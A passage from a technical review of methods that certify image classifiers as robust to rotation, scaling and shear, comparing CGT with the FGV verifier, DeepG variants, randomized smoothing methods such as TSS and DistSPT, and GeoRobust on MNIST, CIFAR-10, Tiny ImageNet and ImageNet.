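Training needs new bounds for every batch of images, and earlier verifiers were far too slow for that. Semantify-NN takes 22.81 seconds to compute the pixel intervals of 128 rotated CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, the intervals alone would take about 2.5 hours for one pass through the 50,000 training images, and more than nine days for the 90 passes that CGT makes. FGV (fast geometric verifier) computes the intervals for a batch in 0.0026 seconds, and a full training pass takes about 6 seconds.

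FGV saves time by computing the intervals for the source positions and the interpolation weights once for the whole batch, since they depend only on the angles and the image size. More than 99 percent of the weights are usually zero, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones. It then multiplies them by the pixel values and adds up the products, which a graphics processor can do for all pixels and images in parallel.

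Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 pixel image enlarged or shrunk by up to 2 percent. The top left pixel has the value 0.55. Its new value is a weighted sum in which its old value has a weight between 0.96 and 1, its two nearest neighbours have weights of up to 0.02 each, and the centre pixel has a weight of up to 0.0004. FGV multiplies these weight ranges by the pixel values and adds the products, which gives a range from 0.53 to 0.57. The true maximum is 0.55, because the neighbours gain weight only when the pixel itself loses some.

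Inside the network, FGV also uses intervals. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. A ReLU unit is applied to both ends of the interval. These steps cost little more than running the network twice.

### Turning the bounds into a loss

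For each training image, CGT draws a random angle $\theta$ from the allowed range and puts a small interval around it. FGV computes bounds on the scores for that interval. CGT then combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of all the others into a worst-case list of scores, $\hat f$. The loss is

$$L = \beta\,\ell\bigl(f(g_x(\theta)),\,c\bigr) + (1-\beta)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(g_x([\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu])),\,c\bigr).$$

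Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and $\nu$ is the half-width of the interval. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. The weight $\beta$ then falls from 1 to 0.5 while $\nu$ grows from 0 to its final value.

Suppose a two-class network gives a rotated cat the scores 3.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", and the bounds extend 1.0 above and below each score. In the worst case "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" 2.5, so the proof fails and the worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{0.5}) ≈ 0.97$. If training halves the width of the bounds, the worst-case scores become 2.5 and 2.0. The proof then succeeds and the loss drops to 0.47, although the network's actual scores have not changed. CGT therefore rewards a network for being easy to verify as well as for being right, whereas worst-of-$k$ training rewards only correct answers on the images it tries.

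Ideally, the loss would cover every piece of the range for every image, but with the 0.001-degree pieces that Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 rotations, that would mean 20,000 pieces per image. Training instead draws one piece at random for each image, which covers the range on average over many passes. This sampling does not prove robustness, so FGV checks every piece for a test image after training.

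### Results on small images

Yang and colleagues compared CGT and FGV with the previous best combination, which ran DeepG on networks trained against both pixel noise and transformed images. They ran FGV on all 10,000 test images but DeepG on only 100. Each cell gives the accuracy on original images in percent, the certified accuracy by deterministic proof, and the seconds per image.

| Images | Transformations | CGT and FGV | Noise training and DeepG |
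|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 99.1 / 94.2 / 0.00045 | 99.1 / 86 / 19.12 |
| MNIST | Translation up to 2 pixels in each direction | 99.2 / 89.8 / 0.0090 | 99.1 / 77 / 367.82 |
| MNIST | Scaling and rotation of 5 (percent or degrees), changes of contrast and brightness | 99.1 / 92.6 / 0.0048 | 99.3 / 34 / 155.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 80.5 / 63.2 / 0.465 | 71.2 / 65 / 78.18 |
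| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 2 degrees with shear up to 2 percent | 70.1 / 51.0 / 0.263 | 68.5 / 39 / 18.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling and rotation of 1, slight changes of contrast and brightness | 71.3 / 42.3 / 2.725 | 73.2 / 43 / 163.26 |

FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times as fast as DeepG. Much, but not all, of this speedup comes from the graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, with one image at a time, FGV still computed interval bounds for rotation 135 to 221 times as fast as Semantify-NN.

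From these results, Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network for certification and checking it with a fast, imprecise verifier works better than applying a precise verifier to a network without such training. Later results from Cohen and colleagues contradict this for MNIST rotations, where DeepG with 1-degree pieces proved 98 of 100 images robust, more than either CGT or FGV. The conclusion is more likely to hold where several parameters vary together and narrow pieces require much more computation.

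CGT also produced the first deterministic proofs of geometric robustness on Tiny ImageNet. In the next table, CNN7 is a plain seven-layer convolutional network, and WideResNet is a residual network with many channels per layer. Each cell gives accuracy on original images and certified accuracy.

| Transformation | CNN7 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shear up to 2 percent | 27.3 / 18.7 | 35.5 / 25.7 |
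| Scaling up to 2 percent | 26.1 / 15.2 | 33.1 / 21.3 |
| Rotation up to 5 degrees | 26.0 / 13.1 | 32.2 / 17.4 |

### Bounding a steering angle

The driving network returns a steering angle instead of a class, so FGV computes a range that contains the network's output for all rotations of up to 2 degrees of a road scene from a collection by the online school Udacity. During training, CGT penalises the distance from each end of this range to the recorded angle. Yang and colleagues also trained two networks on rotated images without bounds, one of them with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The certified error is calculated from the worse end of the proved range instead of the prediction. All figures are averages in degrees.

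| Training | Error | Certified error | Width of the proved range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated images | 6.07 | 97.56 | 180 |
| Rotated images and dropout | 4.85 | 96.65 | 178 |
| CGT | 5.36 | 8.05 | 5.43 |

For the two networks trained without CGT, the verifier proved practically nothing, since its bounds allowed any steering angle between −90 and 90 degrees. Those networks may still be quite stable under rotation. For the CGT network, rotation adds at most about 2.7 degrees to the average error, half its error on unrotated scenes. CGT also beat plain training on unrotated scenes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting, but dropout did better still.

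The result applies to single images and does not establish how large a steering error has to be to be dangerous. An error of up to 5 degrees on every frame could be harmless at walking pace but dangerous on a motorway.

### What another verifier finds

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on the CGT networks. They chose the width of its pieces so that it would certify about the same share of the 10,000 test images as FGV, and then compared the times. The percentages are therefore nearly equal by design, and Super-DeepG might have certified more images with narrower pieces. Each cell gives FGV's figure, then Super-DeepG's.

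| CGT network and transformation | Width of a piece | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30 degrees | 0.25° / 2° | 94.2 / 94.3 | 0.0020 / 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 0.0002° / 0.0125° | 63.2 / 63.1 | 1.04 / 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shear up to 2 percent | 0.002% / 0.1% | 18.7 / 19.4 | 0.17 / 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling up to 2 percent | 0.002% / 0.1% | 15.2 / 15.9 | 0.16 / 0.48 |
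| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5 degrees | 0.001° / 0.08° | 13.1 / 13.0 | 0.79 / 1.28 |

The results are different for networks trained without CGT. The next table gives the highest share of 100 images that FGV certified at any piece width, with the seconds per image in brackets.

| Network and transformation | Correct on original images | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 74 | 23 (44.40) | 65 (1.90) |
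| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1 percent | 79 | 24 (2.02) | 75 (0.20) |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2 percent | 72 | 23 (7.54) | 69 (0.18) |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30 degrees | 98 | 70 (2.81) | 98 (0.40) |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5 degrees | 59 | 10 (about 10) | 18 (3.73) |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling up to 2 percent | 59 | 35 (12.96) | 36 (4.34) |
| Tiny ImageNet, shear up to 2 percent | 59 | 47 (8.96) | 48 (3.16) |

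For CIFAR-10 rotations, making the pieces ten times narrower raised FGV's time to 443 seconds but left its share at 23 percent. The loose bounds that Cohen and colleagues blame cannot be the whole reason, because in exact arithmetic FGV's intervals shrink towards single values as the pieces get narrower, so it would eventually prove every image that Super-DeepG can. Rounding may contribute, because across the narrowest pieces, which are 0.000002 degrees wide, the source of a corner pixel moves by less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers the size of its coordinates.

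At least 42 of the 100 images in the rotation test were robust, but FGV could not prove it. A low share of images verified by FGV is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile.

The Tiny ImageNet network is an exception, because FGV nearly ties with Super-DeepG on scaling and shear. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that this network was trained mostly with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that uses interval bounds, against pixel noise of up to 1/255. So FGV can work well on a network that was not trained with it. Training with another kind of interval bounds seems to be enough, at least for small movements.

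Training against pixel noise only partly substitutes for training against rotations, though. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) used certified training against several kinds of pixel noise, then ran FGV on the resulting networks. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV proved between 28 and 37 percent of images robust, compared with 63 percent for CGT. For small rotations combined with shear, their best network reached 41 percent and CGT reached 51 percent. CGT seems to have no published successor, and Cohen and colleagues still used its networks in 2026.

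CGT does not make a network easy for every verifier to certify. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Super-DeepG needed pieces of 0.0125 degree to certify 63 percent on the CGT network, while pieces of 1 degree were enough to certify 65 percent on the network trained against noise. The likely reason is that CGT trained its network on smaller pixel changes. Its pixel intervals were less than 0.001 wide for this task, whereas noise of 2/255, a common limit in noise training, lets a pixel vary over a range of 0.016. A verifier that uses wide pieces works better with a network that is stable over the larger range. CGT didn't train for that stability because FGV's very narrow pieces don't require it.

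### The price in accuracy

The clearest measurement of the trade-off is on CIFAR-10 rotations, where Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture in four ways and ran FGV on each network.

| Training | Correct on original images | Certified accuracy with FGV |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated images only | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| Rotated images and noise attacks | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| Rotated images and interval bounds for noise | 62.2 | 46.4 |
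| CGT | 80.5 | 63.2 |

CGT lowered accuracy by 3.2 points here, far less than interval training against noise, and by only 0.2 points on MNIST translations. The loss depends on how wide the training intervals are. For CIFAR-10 rotations combined with shear, doubling the number of transformation parameters made such narrow pieces impractical, and the average pixel interval in training was 33 times as wide. In that setting, widening the pieces from the narrowest tested raised certified accuracy from 45.6 to 51.7 percent and lowered accuracy on original images from 73.5 to 69.8 percent. Widening them further lowered both.

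The much larger accuracy gap on Tiny ImageNet doesn't measure the accuracy lost by training with CGT. The CNN7 networks with CGT classify 26 to 27 percent of original images correctly, against 59 percent for the network from the verification competition, but the competition network is a residual network with 19 layers, and its training was certified too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) confirms that the benchmark goes back to 2022, when its makers reported an accuracy of 35.04 percent, about the same as the WideResNet with CGT.

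The 59 percent comes from only the first 100 test images. A network that is right 35 percent of the time would almost never classify 59 of 100 random images correctly, so these must be unusually easy for it, perhaps because the files are sorted by class and the first 100 cover only a few of the 200 classes. The same doubt applies to Super-DeepG's certified accuracy on this network. Its 48 percent for shear cannot hold for the full test set if the network classifies only 35 percent of that set correctly.

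A better reference point is the undefended ResNet18 in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), which classified 58.2 percent of Tiny ImageNet correctly. That is about 31 points above the CNN7 networks and 23 to 26 above the WideResNet. Architecture explains part of the gap, since moving from CNN7 to WideResNet gained 6 to 8 points under the same training. It is unknown how much of the rest is due to CGT, because Yang and colleagues did not report either network's accuracy after ordinary training.

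## What does random smoothing guarantee on ImageNet?

The deterministic proofs described so far have only reached images of 64 by 64 pixels, while random smoothing works on full ImageNet photographs. It certifies a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that a base network predicts most often over many randomly altered copies of the input. The certificate depends only on the base network's predictions, so a larger network just makes the calculation slower. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network alone.

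### From a vote to a certified range

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended smoothing from pixel noise to transformation parameters. Their smoothed classifier draws random parameters from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, transforms the picture with each of them, and lets the base network vote on the results. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network returns the winning class for such a copy, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The transformation must also be composable, which means that applying it with parameter $\gamma$ and then with $\beta$ gives the same picture as applying it once with $\beta + \gamma$. The winner of the vote then stays the same for every transformation $\gamma$ with

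$$\|\gamma\| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and about 1.28 for $p = 0.9$. If only $p_A$ is known, setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ gives a limit of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Sideways shifts by whole pixels compose exactly if columns leaving on the right re-enter on the left. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 pixels and the network answers "cat" for 9,000 of 10,000 randomly shifted copies. A standard confidence bound puts the true probability of "cat" at 0.89 or higher, with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Since $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.89) ≈ 12.3$ pixels, the vote still returns "cat" for every shift of up to 12 pixels.

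The formula assumes the worst-case network, which would output "cat" for every total shift below 12.3 pixels to the right and "dog" for every larger one. On the unmoved picture, "cat" gets 89 percent of the vote. If someone moves the picture 12.3 pixels to the right, the total shifts are centred on that boundary and the vote is tied. Any other network with the same share of votes tolerates at least as large a shift.

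The number of samples also limits the range. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.9993 and the certified range is 3.2$\sigma$. Using 100,000 copies raises the range only to 3.8$\sigma$. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) used 100,000 samples to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet. With $\sigma$ = 20 pixels, the range cannot exceed 76 pixels, so the certified accuracy was zero. It was 50.0 percent with $\sigma$ = 30 and 55.4 percent with $\sigma$ = 40.

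Those shifts fill the empty border with a mirror image of the picture. Li and colleagues treat them as composable, but this is not strictly true under their definition. Columns that leave the frame are lost, so shifting right and then left by the same amount does not restore the picture. A program can certify shifts without this assumption by checking every one, as VeriVis does, since there are only about 31,400 whole-pixel shifts of up to 100 pixels. Li and colleagues report 43.2 percent for this method.

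The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A real system can only use finitely many, so it can occasionally return a different class when the vote is close.

### Two rotations do not add up

Rotation is not composable once a program interpolates the pixels, because each interpolation blurs the picture a little more. Suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and a program shifts it half a pixel to the right with linear interpolation. The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas one shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, Li and colleagues show that a photograph rotated twice by 15 degrees looks much like the same photograph rotated once by 30 degrees, but is not identical to it.

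This breaks the argument behind the formula. For the original picture, the vote is taken over images rotated once, by a random angle $\beta$, but for a picture that an attacker has already rotated by $\gamma$, it is taken over images rotated twice. If rotations were composable, both votes would be over the same family of images, and the attacker would only have shifted the centre of the distribution of angles. With interpolation, the second vote is over slightly blurrier images that the first did not include, so its outcome could differ.

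A certificate for a rotated picture does not guarantee that the original gets the same label either. Fischer and colleagues point out that rotating the picture back does not return the original, so robustness to further rotations does not cover it. With a small amount of added pixel noise, a large enough noise ball around the altered picture contains the original, so a certificate for that ball applies to both.

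### DistSPT: a limit on the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues measure the difference between rotating twice and rotating once. If $T_\beta(x)$ is the picture $x$ after rotation by $\beta$ and interpolation, the interpolation error is

$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x) = T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

Its size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, which is 0.61 in the row of five pixels. Suppose $E$ is an upper limit on this length for every rotation the attacker may use. A classifier that returns the same label for all images within a distance $E$ of the once-rotated picture also gives that label to the twice-rotated one. Rotations then behave as if they were composable, and the formula applies again.

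Ordinary smoothing over pixel noise produces a classifier of this kind, so the method needs two nested votes. For each random angle, an inner vote over noisy copies of the picture decides a label, and an outer vote combines the labels from all the angles. With 1,000 angles and 1,000 noisy copies for each, one picture requires a million runs of the network.

To find $E$, the program draws random angles $\beta$ and computes intervals that enclose the error for the whole range of attack angles. It splits that range into parts to tighten the intervals. A limit on the error that holds for every $\beta$ would be hard to compute, so Fischer and colleagues accept one that fails with a small probability $\rho$. To account for this, they subtract $\rho$ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$. With $\sigma$ = 10 degrees, $p_A$ = 0.89 and $\rho$ = 0.01, this correction reduces the certified range from 12.3 to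 11.7 degrees.

The guarantee depends on how $E$ is computed. DistSPT can compute it separately for each test image or in advance from the training images. If it is computed in advance, the limit holds only for a certain share of new pictures. Both options support statements about a test set. IndivSPT is for a system that receives a picture someone may already have rotated. Because the original is unavailable, IndivSPT encloses every original that could have produced the received picture and computes $E$ for all of them. This guarantee is the most useful in operation, since a camera system never sees the untransformed picture, but it requires a lot of computation and gives looser limits. The other methods in this field, including deterministic enclosures, start from a known original.

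Fischer and colleagues report robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50 percent of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. For full ImageNet, Li and colleagues give a figure of 16 percent. The interval calculation was too slow and too loose for such large images, so Fischer and colleagues estimated the error from samples. The 16 percent therefore holds only against an attacker who tries ten random rotations and keeps the most damaging one, and other angles could still cause a misclassification.

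### TSS: a grid of angles with a noise ball around each

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues dispense with the vote over angles. Their method, TSS, smooths only over pixel noise, and it covers the angles with a grid. For each angle $\alpha_i$ on the grid, the program rotates the picture, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and lets the network vote. The radius formula then certifies a ball of images around each rotated picture. If every rotation in the range lies within one of these balls, and the vote returns the correct class at every grid angle, the whole range has a certificate. The condition is

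$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_i\,\|T_\alpha(x) - T_{\alpha_i}(x)\| \;<\; \sigma \min_i \Phi^{-1}\!\left(p_A^{(i)}\right).$$

The left side is the largest distance from any rotated picture to the nearest one on the grid. It depends on the picture and the grid spacing but not on the network. The right side is the smallest certified radius.

TSS checks a grid of transformations and can also prove robustness between the grid points. The proof requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's output can change. GeoRobust has to estimate this constant from sampled slopes. TSS gets it by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image, because $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ then falls by at most the distance that the image moves, whatever the network.

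The certified balls are small compared with the distances that rotation produces. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, which Li and colleagues used for ImageNet, and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Rotating a 224 by 224 picture that is black on the left and white on the right by 0.022 degree already changes it by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.64, so neighbouring grid angles can be at most 0.044 degree apart. Covering the range from −30 to 30 degrees would take about 1,400 angles. Most photographs have softer edges than this picture, but they also have many more edges.

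To find the largest distance on the left side, TSS samples the range at two levels. Between each pair of neighbouring grid angles it places a second, finer set of angles, with spacing $h$. At these it only rotates the picture and computes the squared distance $g_i$ to the grid picture $T_{\alpha_i}(x)$, without running the network. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of these squared distances, then between the grid angles $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_{i+1}$ the squared distance to the nearer grid picture is at most

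$$M_i = \frac{1}{2}\max_j \min\bigl\{g_i(\gamma_j)+g_i(\gamma_{j+1}),\; g_{i+1}(\gamma_j)+g_{i+1}(\gamma_{j+1})\bigr\} + L\,h,$$

where $\gamma_j$ and $\gamma_{j+1}$ are neighbours in the finer set. This is Shubert's V turned upside down: two rising lines meet at a point that the true distance cannot exceed. In one setting for CIFAR-10, with 556 grid angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, the calculation took less than two seconds. A single-level grid with the same precision would have needed about 200 times as many votes.

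The program computes the constant $L$ from the picture. For each pixel and colour, it multiplies together twice the distance from the centre, the largest difference between neighbouring pixels along the source's path, and the largest pixel value on that path, then adds up the products. The constant printed for rotation lacks a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ that appears in Li and colleagues' lemma on interpolated values. The certificates are still valid, because the last term of the formula for $M_i$ is twice as large as the upside-down V requires.

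TSS stops voting on a grid angle as soon as the radius is large enough, so it usually needs far fewer than the maximum of 10,000 noisy copies per angle. Using all 10,000 at each of 1,400 angles would take 14 million runs of the network per photograph. If the largest distance and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, $p_A$ only has to exceed 0.84, and about 80 unanimous votes are enough to establish that. If an angle still fails after 10,000 votes, TSS stops and does not certify the photograph.

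The printed procedure does not correct its error probability for early stopping. The program recalculates its confidence bound after every batch of votes and stops at the first success, so each additional check is another chance to pass by luck. With 25 checks per angle, a simple upper limit on the error probability would be 2.5 percent per photograph instead of the stated 0.1 percent. The true figure is probably much smaller than 2.5 percent, but the procedure does not quite guarantee 0.1 percent.

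### The certified accuracy on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs with a stated error probability of 0.1 percent and up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle or scaling factor. The percentages in the next table are shares of these photographs, and the times are averages for one certificate on a Tesla T4 graphics processor. The ranges are 30 degrees for rotation, 30 percent for scaling, and 20 or 30 percent for brightness when combined with rotation or scaling. The last two percentages are accuracies under attack for the smoothed classifier and for a network with ordinary training. The ordinary network classified 74.4 percent of the original photographs correctly.

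| Transformation | Smoothed, original images | Probabilistic certificate | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 2,358 |
| Scaling | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 1,201 |
| Rotation and brightness | 45.8 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 | 2,476 |
| Scaling and brightness | 50.8 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 8.8 | 1,402 |

For rotations of up to 30 degrees, 152 of the 500 photographs (30.4 percent) received a certificate. At the stated error rate of 0.1 percent per photograph tested, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5. Testing only 500 photographs adds a larger uncertainty to the certified share, about 4 percentage points in either direction. The attacks failed on another 7.4 percent of the photographs, but these received no certificate, so it is unknown whether the classifier is robust on them.

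The smoothed classifier's accuracy on the original photographs is 28 points lower than the ordinary network's, a loss of more than a third. Under rotation attacks it does barely better than the ordinary network (37.8 against 37.0 percent), and under scaling attacks it does much worse. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to do much damage to an ordinary network, while certification lowers accuracy across all pictures. The smoothed classifier is clearly more robust only when brightness changes too. The ordinary network's results under attack are only upper limits on its robustness, however, and a more thorough search might lower them. For rotation alone, then, smoothing mostly certifies a level of robustness that the ordinary network already shows under attack.

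Most of that loss probably comes from the noise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is enormous for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the base network has to recognise photographs through it. Li and colleagues tried three noise levels for rotation:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Original images | Probabilistic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.50 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| 1.00 | 32.2 | 20.0 |

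More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also makes the vote less decisive. Certified accuracy therefore rises and then falls as noise increases.

The certificate also covers a slightly different image from the one other methods rotate. TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, so that no content enters or leaves as the image rotates. In a square image, this removes 21 percent of the area.

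At 39 minutes per photograph, certifying all 500 would take almost two weeks on one such processor. Smaller images take much less time. On CIFAR-10, TSS needed 53 seconds per image for rotations of up to 10 degrees and certified 70.6 percent of the images. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it needed 141 seconds and certified 63.6 percent. Super-DeepG gave a deterministic proof for 65 percent in the 10-degree test, but on a much smaller network and only 100 images. DistSPT certified 37 percent in the 10-degree test and 22 percent in the 30-degree test.

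The ImageNet figures date from 2021, when Li and colleagues described them as the first nontrivial certificates on the full dataset. It is unclear whether a later smoothing method has surpassed 30.4 percent, so this may not be the current record. Neither Super-DeepG nor H²V replaces it, because Super-DeepG has produced no proofs on full ImageNet and H²V relies on an estimated constant.

### Can smoothing handle combined transformations?

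Wang and colleagues motivate GeoRobust partly by claiming, inaccurately, that Fischer and colleagues' method and Li and colleagues' TSS "cannot handle the combination of multiple geometric transformations". Later they say only that TSS is slow and inefficient for combinations, which is accurate.

TSS certified some combinations of transformations, including rotation with brightness and scaling with brightness. It also certified a mixture of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast for 32.8 percent of ImageNet photographs, but none of these combinations includes two geometric transformations. Li and colleagues say their theory covers rotation, scaling and translation together, but that certifying that combination would take many more samples. They report no test of it.

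TSS can include random brightness in the vote without a finer grid because two changes of brightness add up exactly. Rotation and scaling, however, both involve interpolation, so each needs its own grid, and TSS has to run the vote at every combination of grid values. If rotation needs 1,400 angles and scaling needs as many factors, the grid has almost 2 million points. If each point took as long as in the ImageNet rotation test, one photograph would take more than a month. Combining rotation and scaling is therefore possible in principle but impractical on large pictures unless the ranges are very narrow.

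*DeformRS* (2021), which Wang and colleagues do not discuss, has a version that avoids this growth by smoothing over displacement fields, giving each pixel its own random horizontal and vertical shift. Every rotation, shift, scaling or shear, and every combination of them, corresponds to one such field. A single certificate for all fields up to a certain length therefore covers all of these transformations within that limit.

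The drawback is that this length adds up over the pixels. *DeformRS* reports a certified accuracy of 90 percent on MNIST and 60 percent on CIFAR-10 for fields with a total length of up to 2 pixels. A field that moves all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 pixels has a length of $2\sqrt{1024} = 64$, so the certificate covers a uniform shift of only 0.06 pixel, a rotation of about 0.27 degree, or a combination such as 0.04 pixel with 0.19 degree. *DeformRS* acknowledges that this version certifies only imperceptible deformations, because it has to allow for every other field of the same length, including ones that scramble the picture locally.

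### Did GeoRobust beat TSS?

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with several certification methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that it outperformed them in every test. One of those methods was GSmooth, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to Wang and colleagues, GSmooth trains an image-to-image network to imitate the transformation and applies random smoothing to the imitation. They list GSmooth as unable to scale to large networks.

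The table gives percentages of test images. The third column shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the attacks that Li and colleagues ran, and the last column shows the share of images with a positive estimated lower bound.

| Test | TSS certificate | TSS under attack | GSmooth certificate | GeoRobust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50 degrees | 97.4 | 98.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
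| MNIST, scaling up to 30 percent | 97.2 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.6 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30 degrees | 63.6 | 69.4 | – | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30 percent | 58.8 | 67.0 | 54.3 | 63.4 |

GeoRobust's higher figures give the share of images for which a grid search found no adversarial transformation, which does not certify that those images are robust. Certified figures exclude any robust images that the method fails to certify, so ranking the two kinds of figure by size favours the method without a guarantee.

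The two methods probably also tested different functions. TSS certifies the vote over noisy copies. Wang and colleagues took the trained networks that Li and colleagues had published and defined the margin with the network's scores for a single transformed picture. They mention neither noise nor votes. GeoRobust also made about 244 queries per image and needed only 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, where the network was a ResNet101. If each query had been a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, the network would have run 2.4 million times in less than a second, so GeoRobust almost certainly searched the base network. The two columns would therefore describe different classifiers even if the guarantees were equal, and either classifier can fail at an angle where the other is right.

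The speed comparison has similar problems. Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust's 2.4 seconds for one parameter on ImageNet with 1,201 seconds for TSS. The TSS figure is for scaling, and rotation took almost twice as long. TSS also covered scaling of up to 30 percent, against 10 percent for GeoRobust, and ran on a different graphics processor. The difference would remain large under equal conditions, since searching for one bad transformation takes much less computation than certifying that none exists.

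Wang and colleagues did not compare accuracy on ImageNet. When they loaded the published ImageNet networks, the one for rotation classified only 20.8 percent of the original photographs correctly, although Li and colleagues had reported 46.2 percent. The one for scaling reached 26.6 percent instead of 50.8. Wang and colleagues concluded that they had failed to load the networks properly, and tested an ordinary ResNet50 instead. Its 58 percent for rotations of up to 20 degrees is not comparable with the 30.4 percent for TSS, because the network, the range of rotations and the kind of result all differ.

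The missing noise might explain the failure. Li and colleagues trained each base network on noisy pictures and reported the accuracy of the vote over noisy copies. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the noise was weak, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.12, and the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured differ from the published ones by at most 1.4 points. On ImageNet the standard deviation was 0.5, and a network trained on such noisy pictures may do badly on clean ones. If so, the files were intact, and the test left out the noisy copies that the classifier needs. A difference in how the pictures were prepared could also be responsible. Running the ImageNet networks again with noise and a vote would show whether the missing noise was the cause.

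## How robust are the large classifiers that have been tested?

Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers from TIMM, a public collection of trained networks. They combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. The rotation alone can move the corners of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 55 pixels.

The search stopped after 150 rounds or 3,000 queries, whichever came first. It had a depth limit of 6 and allowed up to two boxes of each size per round. It averaged 805 to 1,661 queries per photograph, depending on the network, so the limit on rounds must have ended most searches. A photograph took 3 to 11 seconds.

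The paper doesn't give the number of photographs. It was probably 500, because 52 of the 54 accuracy figures are multiples of 0.2 percent. With 500 photographs, the sampling error on a single figure is up to about 4 percentage points in either direction.

In the next table, ViT, BEiT, Swin, XCiT and PiT are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare them with one another in attention layers. The number after a name is the width of a patch in pixels. Mixer and gMLP also use patches but have no attention layers. The other networks are convolutional. All figures except the parameter counts are percentages of the test photographs.

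| Classifier | Original images | Attack accuracy | Positive estimated lower bound | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT, 16 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 230 |
| BEiT, 16 | 83.8 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 65 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 45 |
| ResNet50 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.12 | 26 |
| ResNet152 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 60 |
| WideResNet50 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 69 |
| Large ViT, 16 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 | 300 |
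| ViT, 16 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 86 |
| gMLP | 77.96 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 19 |
| XCiT | 76.8 | 40.4 | 20.6 | 84 |
| Inception v4 | 78.4 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 43 |
| PiT | 79.4 | 36.6 | 20.0 | 74 |
| Swin | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 | 88 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 75.0 | 30.6 | 27.0 | 24 |
| Inception v3 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 24.2 | 24 |
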